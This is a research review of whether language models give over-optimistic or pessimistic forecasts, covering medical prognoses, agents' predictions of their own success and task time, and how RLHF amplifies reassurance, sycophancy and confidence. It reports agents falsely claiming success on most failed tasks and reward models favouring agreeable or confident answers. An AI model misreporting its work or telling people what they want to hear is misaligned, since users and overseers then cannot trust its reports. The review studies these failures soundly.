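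GPT-5.6-Sol's average survival curve stayed close to the real one for about three years in the public data and five years in the private data. After that, it increasingly underestimated survival for nearly all the cancers in both sets. For prostate cancer in the public data and breast cancer in the private data, a statistical model trained on similar patients was consistently too optimistic, while GPT-5.6-Sol was consistently too pessimistic. One possible reason for this pessimism is that published ten-year survival rates describe people diagnosed more than ten years ago, before some current treatments existed.

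The study is inconsistent about the model's overall calibration. According to the results section, GPT-5.6-Sol failed a formal calibration test for every cancer in both sets of records, but the discussion section describes it as well calibrated for colorectal and prostate cancer in the private set. This contradiction doesn't affect the finding that the model underestimates long-term survival, which comes from a separate comparison.

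*Cancer Type, Stage and Prognosis Assessment from Pathology Reports using LLMs* (2025) reports a less consistent pattern, with models tending to give extreme prognoses that were either too optimistic or too severe. The models were therefore given the average survival time for each cancer and eight examples. The published version covers 593 reports but gives only accuracy scores, so readers can't tell which error was more common.

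### Whether caution explains the gloom

| Patients | Model | Died | Model's forecast of death | Error in the chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest | GPT-4 | 43% | 44% | −1 point |
| Stroke | GPT-4 | 13% | 35% | −22 points |
| Surgery after massive stroke | GPT-4 | 26% | 25% (yes-or-no answers) | +1 point |
| Surgery after massive stroke | GPT-4o | 26% | 66% (yes-or-no answers) | −40 points |
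| Brain hemorrhage | GPT-5.3 Instant | 20% | At least 39% | −19 points or worse |

In each of these groups, fewer than half of the patients died. Hedging toward 50% would therefore raise the forecasts of death, which could explain much of the error for the Haifa stroke patients. Hedging also fits the cardiac arrest result, because the death rate of 43% is so close to 50% that hedging would barely change the average forecast.

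The models' pessimism more likely comes from giving too much weight to signs of danger than from hedging. That would fit the earlier finding that their estimates of a patient's risk move further after bad news than after good. Hedging doesn't explain the brain hemorrhage forecasts, because pulling every forecast a fifth of the way toward 50% would raise an average of 20% to only 26%, and a cautious model wouldn't give a third of the patients at least an 86% chance of dying. It doesn't easily explain the cancer results either. Pancreatic cancer kills most patients well within ten years, so hedging should have raised the forecasts of their long-term survival.

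This evidence doesn't show what probability of survival a model would assign to a patient with a 2% chance. Testing that would require the model's probability for each patient in a large group, nearly all of whom died and a few of whom lived. The hospice patients in Chicago would be suitable, but nobody has published such a test.

### Patients who had all died

One study did look only at deaths, and it reached the opposite conclusion. In *Unmasking and Quantifying Racial Bias of Large Language Models*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) took 183 published case reports of patients who had died after treatment, removed the endings, and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether each patient had lived or died. GPT-3.5 was right 59.3% of the time and GPT-4 only 31.5%. The researchers concluded that both models were too optimistic and blamed RLHF for steering them toward happy outcomes.

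The data can't support that conclusion. Every patient had died, so any mistake had to be optimistic, and a model that predicted death for everybody would have scored 100%. The cardiac arrest study shows why survivors need to be included. GPT-4's yes-or-no answers predicted death for 194 of the 309 patients who died in that study, or 63%. If we looked only at those patients, we would conclude that GPT-4 was too optimistic about more than a third of them, but its average forecast for all patients was within a percentage point of the actual rate.

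Doctors' predictions look poor on the same test. *Combined Use of Clinician Prediction of Survival and the Palliative Prognostic Index* (2026) reports on 113 patients with advanced cancer who died in hospital, half of them within nine days. Their doctors had expected 69 to live for more than three weeks.

The way Yang and colleagues prepared the reports may also have made survival look more likely. They had a model delete every sentence about the patient's condition toward the end of treatment, which would remove signs of decline as well as the death itself. And they didn't test a model without RLHF, so their explanation for the low scores is a guess.

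### When a model won't give a prognosis

Another problem with GPT-4's score is that the model often avoided predicting outcomes. Yang and colleagues report that it gave no definite length of hospital stay in 38% of responses, compared with 19% for GPT-3.5, and they link this caution to its low accuracy on deaths. If it also gave no prediction about survival in 38% of responses, then about 31% of its responses would be "died" and 30% would be "lived". Those figures would show no lean toward good news, but counting every missing prediction as a failure to predict death would make the model look optimistic.

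In a larger example with 100 patients, 5% of the sickest half and 75% of the others will survive, for an overall survival rate of 40%. One model gives correct forecasts but declines to answer for the sickest half. A second moves every forecast a fifth of the way toward 50%, and a third doubles everyone's odds of survival.

| Model | Forecast for the sickest half | Forecast for the others | Signed error where it answers | Signed error if no answer counts as survival |
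|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines | None | 75% | 0 | +47.5 points |
| Hedges | 14% | 70% | +2 points | +2 points |
| Optimistic | 9.5% | 85.7% | +7.6 points | +7.6 points |

In the last column, the only model with correct forecasts looks the most optimistic by far. Leaving out the missing answers corrects its score but hides a serious fault, because the model gives no prognosis to the patients who most need one. Researchers should therefore report how often a model declines to answer, separately for sicker and healthier patients, and calculate the signed error only from the forecasts it gives. They also need both groups to tell hedging from optimism, because of the floor problem.

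In research, models now refuse less often to give a prognosis, at least when the prompt requires a number. GPT-4 gave no mortality estimate in 8.6% of its responses about the Haifa stroke patients, while the doctors in Chicago refused in 18 of 504 cases (3.6%). GPT-5.3 Instant gave a number for all 435 patients with a brain hemorrhage under all four prompts, and GPT-5.6-Sol answered every query about cancer. But Zambrano Chaves and colleagues chose GPT-5.6-Sol from nine models partly because it always answered, so its response rate doesn't show how often models usually answer.

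These prompts also measure what Lamont and Christakis call foreseeing (forming a prognosis), not foretelling (communicating it). A model that gives a researcher "0.86" may give a frightened relative a different number or none, depending partly on how its developers trained it to talk to people in distress.

### Schizophrenia and depression

In psychiatry, some early chatbots gave gloomier prognoses than clinicians. Elyoseph and Levkovich (2024), in *Comparing the Perspectives of Generative AI, Mental Health Experts*, described an invented 24-year-old with signs of schizophrenia to ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, and asked each one 20 times how the person would do. They compared the answers with an older survey of Australian clinicians. ChatGPT-3.5 never predicted a full recovery with treatment, with or without later relapses, while 52% to 70% of clinicians did, depending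 on the group. The other three models' predictions did not differ significantly from the clinicians'. Those three always predicted that the person would get worse without treatment, while 71% of psychologists and 78% of nurses did. In a companion study on depression, some models' prognoses were again gloomier than clinicians'.

Elyoseph and Levkovich call ChatGPT-3.5's pessimism "disturbing" because it could discourage people from seeking treatment. But an invented patient has no outcome, so the study can't show which prognosis was right. One analysis they cite found that about one in seven people with schizophrenia met its criteria for recovery, and another put complete recovery at 11% to 33%. Those studies define recovery more strictly than the survey did, but the clinicians may still have been too hopeful and the chatbot closer to the truth.

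Studies in this field often lack real outcomes. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health* (Lokadjaja, Kho and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 studies and found that only 13 had compared models with clinicians' assessments using data from real patients.

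## Model forecasts of their own success and of how long tasks take

Researchers can check a model's forecast of its own work within minutes. They ask the model for its chance of success, let it attempt the task and grade the result, whereas a doctor's prognosis may take months to check. Forecasts of a model's own work are also more comparable than prognoses to the human evidence on optimism bias, because most of that evidence concerns people judging their own futures.

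### The planning fallacy

People tend to finish their work later than they expect. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to completing a thesis and asked when they would hand it in. The 33 who finished before the records ended had predicted 34 days on average and took 56. Fewer than a third of the students finished by the date they had called their most accurate estimate, so the delays were not limited to a few very late theses. The students also gave a date assuming that "everything went as poorly as it possibly could", and fewer than half finished by then.

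In a second study, the students were on average 74% sure they would finish a coursework project by the date they predicted, but they finished 37% of the projects by then. According to *Backward planning*, a later paper, researchers have since found this tendency to underestimate how long tasks take in a wide range of personal, academic and work-related tasks.

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, had already named this error the planning fallacy and proposed that it happens because people picture the steps of their plan and ignore the record of similar cases. A builder thinks about the deliveries, the weather and the crew, and expects each to go well. But if ten things each have an independent 10% chance of delaying the building, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Asking how long similar buildings usually take avoids this mistake, because those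 times include the delays. Kahneman and Tversky add that people often underestimate the time needed even when they are penalized for it, so wishful thinking can't be the whole explanation.

Buehler and colleagues found support for this account when they asked students to think aloud while predicting. About 71% of the students' thoughts concerned how the work would go, 3% concerned possible problems and 7% concerned earlier projects. In a later study with a one-hour computer assignment, students who first described their earlier assignments still finished a day later than predicted, much like students who hadn't. The bias disappeared only when students also wrote a story in which they finished this assignment at their usual time. On average, they then predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0. Their typical error was no smaller than the other students', though, because some of them were now too pessimistic.

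Students underestimated how long their assignments would take, predicting 5.5 days when they needed 6.8. Observers who read about the assignments overestimated the time, predicting 8.5 days. The planning fallacy is therefore a bias about one's own work, so a model that had learned it from people should be too optimistic about its own tasks but not about other people's.

A language model also has trouble basing its forecasts on its own past results. Its training text can describe how long people take to write a thesis, but not how often this particular model succeeds, because people wrote the text before the model existed.

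### How often agents expect to succeed

An AI agent is a language model that can run commands, read the results and choose the next step, often dozens of times. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 100 repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a difficult software benchmark. Another agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished repair.

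| Model | Actual success | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three quarters | After the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The estimates made before the work were also too high, and Gemini 3 Pro's averaged 99%. Hedging can't explain errors like these, because moving an estimate from 22% toward 50% can't raise it to 77%. The paper says that all its results show overconfidence, but Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate was 10 points too low three quarters of the way through the work.

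The falling estimates contain almost no information about which attempts would fail. Throughout the work, the average estimates for successful and failed attempts stayed within 5 points of each other, and Claude's estimates fell slightly further on the successful ones. The prompt asked the estimating agent to consider whether there were "signs of confusion", which could have lowered its estimates even when the work was going well.

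Seeing the finished repair didn't help either. All three models separated successes from failures slightly better before the work than after it, although the differences could be due to chance. In one case, the agent forecasting before the work gave a change to a web browser a 45% chance because the repair depended on a setting whose exact name it couldn't look up. The agent that reviewed the finished repair found it plausible and gave 82%, but the repair failed. (Asking the reviewing agent to hunt for bugs instead lowers such estimates, by up to 15 points.)

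The choice of tasks may account for part of the error. Models fail most tasks in SWE-bench Pro, but an agent that reads only a bug report and some code may give a forecast that doesn't reflect that failure rate. If it solves 70% of ordinary repair requests, a forecast of 70% is reasonable for those requests but too high for this benchmark. The hospice studies had a similar problem, since doctors' forecasts look worse when patients are chosen because they are dying.

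### When failure costs money

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran three experiments that deal with some of these problems. In the first, they asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks. They turned off the models' hidden reasoning so that the models couldn't solve a task before forecasting. Every model overestimated its success rate. The error shrank steadily in more capable Claude models but showed no trend in the GPT and Llama families.

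In the second experiment, a model received nine work contracts one after another. Each paid $1 if the model solved a programming task and cost it $1 if it failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, which means accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the prompt, so the model could see its record so far.

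All the models still put their chance of success above 50% at the ninth contract, but the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned considerably more by the end. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts by the fifth, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost no profit. The improvement came mainly from turning down more work, because the models got only slightly better at telling which tasks they could do. All the models made roughly rational choices given their stated probabilities, but they lost money because those probabilities were too high. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, by contrast, models failed to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to abstain.

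Staying above 50% after several failures isn't necessarily a refusal to learn. Suppose a model starts at 80% and gives that belief the same weight as ten earlier tasks, eight of them successful. If it then solves four of eight contracts, its estimate should be

(8 + 4) / (10 + 8) = 67%

It is harder to defend a model that barely changes its estimate of its own success after seeing results. Such a model may learn more from successes than from failures, a pattern Schubert and colleagues found when they fitted a learning rule to an early Claude model. With that model's learning rates, a true success rate of 50% leads to a long-run belief of about 90%. Researchers could test this explanation on the contract data by comparing how far each estimate rises after a success and falls after a failure.

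In the third experiment, ten models made a new forecast of their success after every step of nearly 500 software repairs. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on the tasks they would solve and slowly on the ones they wouldn't, so by the late steps they were fairly sure they would succeed at both. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

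This seems to conflict with the table above, in which Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell sharply. But the models, tasks and forecasters differed. Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues had another agent judge it. The contrast resembles the one between Buehler's students and their observers, but little can be concluded from it until someone asks both agents the same question.

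People are overconfident about their own performance too, though they seem better at correcting themselves. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study that asked people and four chatbots to predict their scores on trivia questions, a drawing game and other tasks. In an example from the study's lead author, people who expected 18 correct answers and got 15 would afterwards estimate that they had got about 16. The chatbots didn't adjust this way. Google's Gemini expected to recognize 10 of 20 sketches, recognized about one and then estimated that it had recognized 14. Agents make similar mistakes when reporting on their work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested agents on everyday app tasks and found that those that announce when they have finished falsely claimed success in 76% of their failures.

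### Tasks that the agent cannot complete

A task that an agent can't complete is the closest match to a hopeless situation. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, made 1,036 such tasks. They ran several agents on ordinary tasks, then removed the tools that every successful attempt had used. For example, an agent might have to make a payment without access to the payment system. People who checked 283 of the tasks agreed that about 94% were impossible.

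Nine models then had to decide whether each task was feasible before starting. On average, GPT-5.5 wrongly went ahead with 23.5% of them and Qwen3.5-9B, a small Alibaba model, with 73.9%. On simulated customer service for shops and airlines, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrongly went ahead with 99%. Dividing the work between a planner and an executor cut the average rate from 54.6% to 17.5%, so the models can often recognize that a tool is missing when the system is set up to check.

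These errors are weak evidence of optimism. Every task in this part of the test was impossible, so any mistake had to be on the hopeful side, as in the study of patients who had all died. The answers were also decisions rather than probabilities. An agent that gives a task a 5% chance might still try it, because trying takes little effort and agents are normally instructed to persist.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested how optimistic models are partway through a task. They recorded complete attempts by five leading models, replayed each one up to a certain point and asked the model either to estimate the remaining cost or to declare the task impossible. In attempts that eventually failed, after 60% of the budget was used, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time. They mostly declared tasks impossible in the last fifth of the attempt.

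The paper calls these attempts "doomed", which assumes that their failure was already settled. Suppose 100 attempts each have a 60% chance of success partway through. A perfectly calibrated model would rate all 100 as feasible, including the 40 or so that later fail, and would seem overoptimistic to anyone who looked only at those failures. In tests on attempts that went on to succeed, the models wrongly rated the task as impossible only 2% to 7% of the time, so they were much more prone to continue in vain than to give up too soon. That could be a bias or a sensible policy of not abandoning work that still has a chance.

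Fewer studies report the probabilities that models give for near-hopeless tasks. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) had three models attempt each command-line task 32 times and asked them to forecast their chance of success from the task description alone. On one task involving login tokens for a web connection, Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 times, so its true chance was probably below 9%. It had forecast an 88% chance of success. The researchers picked this example to illustrate their argument, but the average errors were also large. On the harder of two benchmarks, forecasts exceeded actual success rates by 15 percentage points for GLM-5.2, a large model, and by 24 and 41 points for two small ones.

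GLM-5.2 also forecast 88% on the login task, and it succeeded 26 times out of 32. That forecast was about right for GLM-5.2 but far too high for Qwen3.5-9B. It may have reflected how manageable the task looked rather than what either model could do. On another task, the forecasts did follow ability. Qwen3.5-9B forecast 18% and succeeded once, while GLM-5.2 forecast 96% and succeeded 29 times.

### How long models think they will take

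Leading models usually overestimate how long they will take to do a task, which is the opposite of the planning fallacy, the human tendency to expect to finish too soon. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing a short program or summarizing a text, and then timed them. The typical estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. Two small open models typically underestimated, at 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual duration, but their estimates were not reliably related to how long the tasks took.

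Garikaparthi's explanation is that models learn from their training text how long such work takes a person, but have no clock to measure their own speed, which depends on the hardware and on how busy the service is. Their estimates therefore depend on how difficult a task sounds. In 11 pairs chosen so that the harder-sounding task was quicker, GPT-5 picked the slower task only twice. The models couldn't report the time accurately afterwards either. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for answers that had taken 8, but "30 seconds" for jobs that had taken ten minutes.

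Newer agents make a smaller error in the same direction. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) collected forecasts for 222 tasks, from exam questions to research projects lasting many hours, and compared them with separate runs that had no time limit.

| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Average ratio of forecast to actual time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | About 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 1.4 |
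| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 1.3 |

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko call this the reverse of the planning fallacy. They also found that the models weren't simply quoting human durations. In a preliminary study, an earlier version of Fable estimated that a skilled professional would take about four times as long as it would, and GPT-5.6 Sol estimated about three times as long. The models' estimates seem to reflect that they work faster than people but understate by how much.

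A model that overestimates its own running time is pessimistic by signed error, but that is weak evidence of whether it absorbed human optimism. Suppose people predict that a job will take them 40 minutes and actually need 60, while a model needs 5. A model that divides the human prediction by four will answer 10 minutes, which looks pessimistic even though it started from an optimistic number. A better test would ask the model how long a person will take. Given the plans of Buehler's thesis students, for example, the test would be whether the model predicts the 34 days the students expected or the 56 they took. Benchmarks that record human working times would allow a larger version of this test without relying on a famous study that the model may have memorized.

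The bias also changes direction with the unit. When Lin and colleagues asked models to estimate the resources they still needed, mostly measured in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the estimates were too low more often than too high in all 20 combinations of model and task. Part of this may be statistical. Resource use has no upper limit, and when a few attempts run much longer than the rest, a forecaster who names the most common amount will usually guess too low. But a general hope of finishing early should lower estimates in minutes as well as in tokens, and the estimates in minutes come out too high. This may be because people have written a great deal about how many minutes work takes and almost nothing about how many tokens it takes.

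### Optimism, self-regard or ignorance

Models forecast more success for themselves than they achieve. This is overconfidence by definition, but it could have different causes. A model might lean toward predicting whatever outcome is welcome, which would be optimism. It might overestimate its own abilities in particular. Or it might be unable to estimate its abilities and default to a high number.

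A model's high forecast of its own success can have causes other than optimism. Developers whose repairs fail often post nothing, so a model trained on their writing could learn to associate a plausible repair with success. An uninformative forecast of 50% can also be scored as overconfident. In one check in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a small agent that had not been trained to forecast its failures gave exactly 50% before its first step on every task. It succeeded about 20% of the time, so it would be overconfident by 30 points on a standard score.

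Suppose an agent solves 30% of a set of tasks and forecasts 70%. Three changes to the question would help to separate the explanations.

| Cause of the 70% forecast | Same task, but success is unwelcome | Another model with the same ability does the task | The agent first sees its own 30% record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | 30% or lower | 70% | Still above 30% |
| Inflated view of itself | 70% | 30% | Still above 30% |
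| Ignorance of its ability | 70% | 70% | About 30% |

Models' ratings of other models' work suggest that their overconfidence comes from ignorance more than from favoring themselves. GPT-5.2 Codex rated its own repairs 23 points higher than those from other developers' models, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's repairs 19 points higher than its own, and Kaddour and colleagues found overconfidence whichever model rated whichever model's repairs. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions about themselves with their behavior on several tests. The leading models' predictions matched smaller models' behavior about as well as their own.

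Models' forecasts also change too little with the difficulty of the task, as they would if ignorance were the cause. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) turned models' ratings of their own ability into expected success rates. On a standard set of questions, the rates were about right for its GPT model and 8 percentage points too low for its Claude model. On a hard set, they were 43 points too high for the GPT model and 17 points too high for the Claude model. Hard benchmarks therefore exaggerate overconfidence. A fair study would include tasks that the agent nearly always completes, just as a study of prognosis needs to include patients who survive.

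The evidence from the contracts is mixed on the record column. Some models lowered their estimates after seeing their own failures, as expected if ignorance explains the overestimates, but no model's estimate fell to 50%. The record was only eight results long, and the models had to work out their success rate from it. A simple further test would be to tell a model its success rate on several hundred similar tasks and see whether it still overestimates.

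None of these experiments made success unwelcome, so they can't rule out optimism. Researchers could test for it by having an agent try to break into a test copy of a company's server. They would tell the agent in one version that the company hopes it finds a flaw, and in the other that the company hopes the server is secure. The agent, the server and the chance of getting in would be the same in both. An optimistic model would give a higher probability of breaking in when the company wants the flaw found, while a model that only misjudges its abilities would give the same probability in both versions.

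## What preference training and warmth training do to reassuring forecasts

Post-training had already shaped nearly all the models in these tests, so their errors could reflect what people like to read as well as what people believe. A rater comparing two replies to a worried daughter may prefer the more hopeful one. RLHF would then make hopeful replies more common, even if the base model had learned the correct survival rate. Raters who prefer accurate replies would have the opposite effect.

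### How training amplifies a small preference

In RLHF, a reward model learns from people's comparisons to give each answer a score, its reward. The usual formula links rewards to choices:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

A reward difference of 0.5 therefore means that people choose A about 62% of the time.

Developers then train the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. (The starting model is usually a base model that has already practiced on example answers.) Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

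average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance measures how much the answer probabilities have changed, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward / β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. For any two answers, this means

log-odds after training = log-odds before training + reward difference / β

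where the log-odds are the natural logarithm of one answer's probability divided by the other's.

Suppose the starting model gives the daughter the reassuring answer, 12%, in 30% of its replies and the correct answer, 2%, in the rest. If the reassuring answer has a reward advantage of 0.5 and the penalty β is 0.25, its log-odds rise by 0.5 / 0.25 = 2. This multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4, so the trained model gives it about 76% of the time.

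| Training | Replies that say 12% | Average stated chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30% | 5.0% |
| Reassurance has an advantage of 0.5 | 76% | 9.6% |
| Reassurance has an advantage of 0.5, with half the penalty | 96% | 11.6% |
| Accuracy has an advantage of 0.5 | 5% | 2.5% |

The formula treats reassurance and accuracy alike, so RLHF has no built-in bias toward good news. It amplifies whatever the reward model scores highly. The change looks even sharper at a temperature near 0, where training would move the model's answer from 2% every time to 12% every time.

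Training changes little when the starting model almost always gives the same answer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In the example, if only 1 in 1,000 of the starting model's replies had said 12%, the same reward advantage would have raised that share to 7 in 1,000. The risk is therefore greatest for questions on which the starting model's answers vary.

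Rewarding a warm tone could also raise the forecast, if warm replies tend to contain higher numbers. Suppose a quarter of the starting model's replies are warm, and 60% of those give a forecast of 12%, compared with 20% of the plain replies, so that 30% of all replies again give 12%. If raters ignore the number and give warm replies an advantage of 0.5, the share of warm replies rises to 71% and the share of replies that give 12% rises to 48%. If warm and plain replies gave the higher number equally often, the same reward would change the tone but not the forecasts.

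### What people and reward models prefer

The best evidence on what reward models favor is about agreement with the user, which is related to reassurance but easier to test. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The replies that agreed scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

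They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, the kept reply agreed with the user more often on questions where agreement scored higher and less often on the others, as the theory predicts. Over the full set, a model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before it, even though correction scored higher on most questions. This could happen if the increases in sycophancy were larger than the decreases.

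A majority preference for hopeful answers wouldn't guarantee that training makes them more common, because strong dislikes count heavily. Suppose people choose the hopeful reply 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten. In the tenth, the hopeful reply is so obviously false that only 1% choose it. Over all the comparisons, people still choose hope 54% of the time. But the average log-odds are

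0.9 × ln(0.60 / 0.40) + 0.1 × ln(0.01 / 0.99) ≈ −0.09

and this average decides the direction when training is light, provided that the reward formula fits people's choices. Hopeful replies would become slightly rarer. Raters who firmly reject blatant false hope could therefore offset a widespread mild taste for comfort.

Shapira and colleagues also suspect that sycophancy grows more when the person who wrote the question judges the answers, because that person may share the mistaken belief, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, training on the daughter's thumbs-up would be riskier than training on the judgment of a paid rater who doesn't know her mother.

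Reward models seem to have learned from people to favor agreeable answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with human judges and found that both favored agreeable answers to a similar degree. The reward models favored vague answers much more than people did, which could encourage replies such as "every patient is different" instead of a number. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites evidence that people overestimate how factual assertive answers are.

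None of these studies compared a hopeful prognosis with an accurate one, and sycophancy can also make a forecast too pessimistic. If the daughter writes that her mother is certain to die of a cancer that is usually curable, a sycophantic model will confirm her fear. To test whether RLHF favors hopeful forecasts, researchers could write pairs of prognoses that differ only in the number they give and score them with the same public reward models.

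### Rewards for sounding sure

The evidence that reward models favor confidence is clearer. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took a standard set of answers that people had either preferred or rejected. They made two copies of each answer, adding a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one and from 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently gave the more confident copy a higher reward, whether the answer was good or bad. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a finding that reward models can score a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one.

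Leng and colleagues found that models answering common-sense questions gave a wide range of confidence scores before preference training (RLHF) and mostly scores at the top of the scale afterward. They conclude that RLHF makes calibration worse, but their results are mixed. When Llama 3 8B answered directly, ordinary RLHF raised its calibration error on two of six tests and lowered it on four.

The model's rising accuracy explains this. If a model is overconfident throughout a test, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. On the common-sense questions, that sum rose from 71.8% + 20.8% = 92.6% before RLHF to 76.4% + 17.3% = 93.7% afterwards. By this calculation, RLHF raised average confidence on all six tests, but accuracy rose by more on four of them. Confidence rose by only 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points because the model was already extremely confident before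 RLHF.

Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. One retrains the reward model on answers with added confidence scores, so that it favors high confidence for answers people preferred and low confidence for answers they rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from an answer, calculates the reward for what remains and then applies

final reward = reward + 2 × (reward − recent average) × (confidence − 0.5)

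Suppose the recent average is 0.4. Stating 90% confidence raises an answer's reward from 1.0 to 1.48, but lowers a reward of 0 to −0.32. Stating 10% confidence would raise that reward of 0 to 0.32. On the six tests, both corrections gave Llama 3 8B a lower calibration error than ordinary RLHF did. On the common-sense questions, the error fell from 0.173 to 0.121 with the first correction and to 0.046 with the second.

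Both corrections use people's preferences as a stand-in for truth. This works reasonably well for questions that raters can check. But raters may prefer a hopeful prognosis without knowing whether it is right, and either correction would then make the model more confident in false hope.

A reward for confidence also differs from a reward for good news. If a patient has an 80% chance of recovery, both would push the forecast up. If she has a 2% chance, a reward for good news would favor a higher forecast, such as 12%, while a reward for confidence would favor "she will not recover". Preference training could therefore make a model more optimistic about promising cases and more pessimistic about desperate ones.

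### Calibration before and after post-training

Kadavath and colleagues in 2022 and OpenAI in its 2023 report on GPT-4 found that post-training damaged base models' calibration, according to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026). These findings were about the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible answers. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that post-trained models were better calibrated when they stated their confidence than when researchers read it from those probabilities.

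Later comparisons mostly support the early findings. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six open models from Meta, Alibaba and Google before and after post-training, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but it also raised calibration error by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in chat format added another 2.7 points to the calibration error.

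Stated percentages also became less well calibrated. For Llama 3.1 70B, the calibration error rose from 0.17 in the base model to 0.41 in the chat version, and it rose for the other five models as well. But this part of the study is a harsh test, because the models had to rate all four options for each question as if each were the answer. Three of the four were wrong, so a model that rates any answer it is shown as likely to be correct would do very badly.

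RLHF is not the only source of overconfidence. *BaseCal* (2026) notes that overconfidence also appears after instruction tuning, in which a model is trained on example answers without human comparisons. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points to the benchmarks that developers try to do well on. Most give no points for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score.

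These studies all measure confidence in answers to factual questions, so they are evidence of overconfidence, not optimism. An older result, *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), is more directly relevant to the daughter's question. It compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on reworded questions and found that the chat version's answers depended more on the wording. If newer models have the same weakness, post-training makes their forecasts depend more on whether a relative or a doctor describes the patient.

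### Eleven models before and after post-training

In OptimismBench, Cho and Koshiyama gave 60 pairs of questions about good and bad outcomes to the base and post-trained versions of eleven models. Each model's two versions share the same design and initial training, so post-training should account for most of the difference between them.

| Model | Skew of base model | Skew after post-training | Base answers that were readable |
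|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | At least 91% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | At least 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | At least 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | At least 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | At least 91% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | At least 91% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | At least 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | 58–63% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | 58–63% |
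| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | At least 91% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | 11% |

Skew fell in all five Qwen pairs, by 6 to 16 points, and rose in all four Llama pairs, by 15 to 41 points. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that post-training sets the direction of a model's bias. But Skew adds the stated chances of success and failure, so it can rise without the model becoming more hopeful. Llama-3.2-1B's two answers added up to about 66% on average before post-training and about 107% afterwards. The model may have raised its estimates of success and failure equally.

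The comparison is good evidence that post-training changes the probabilities models state, and that the effect varies by model family. This fits the earlier finding that post-training changed how Llama models continued simulated epidemics. The comparison isn't evidence that Meta's post-training makes models optimistic or that Alibaba's makes them cautious. Cho and Koshiyama have published all the answers, so anyone could check whether post-training raised each model's averaged chance of success, the measure used in the earlier table of six models.

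Missing answers weaken some of the comparisons. The base versions of the two larger Llama models gave a readable answer only about 60% of the time. Cho and Koshiyama attribute this to formatting and report that it was unrelated to whether the question asked about success or failure. The readable answers may still differ from the missing ones. For Mistral-Small-24B, nearly nine in ten base answers are missing, so its small change means very little. Two Llama pairs have nearly complete data, but those models are small, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

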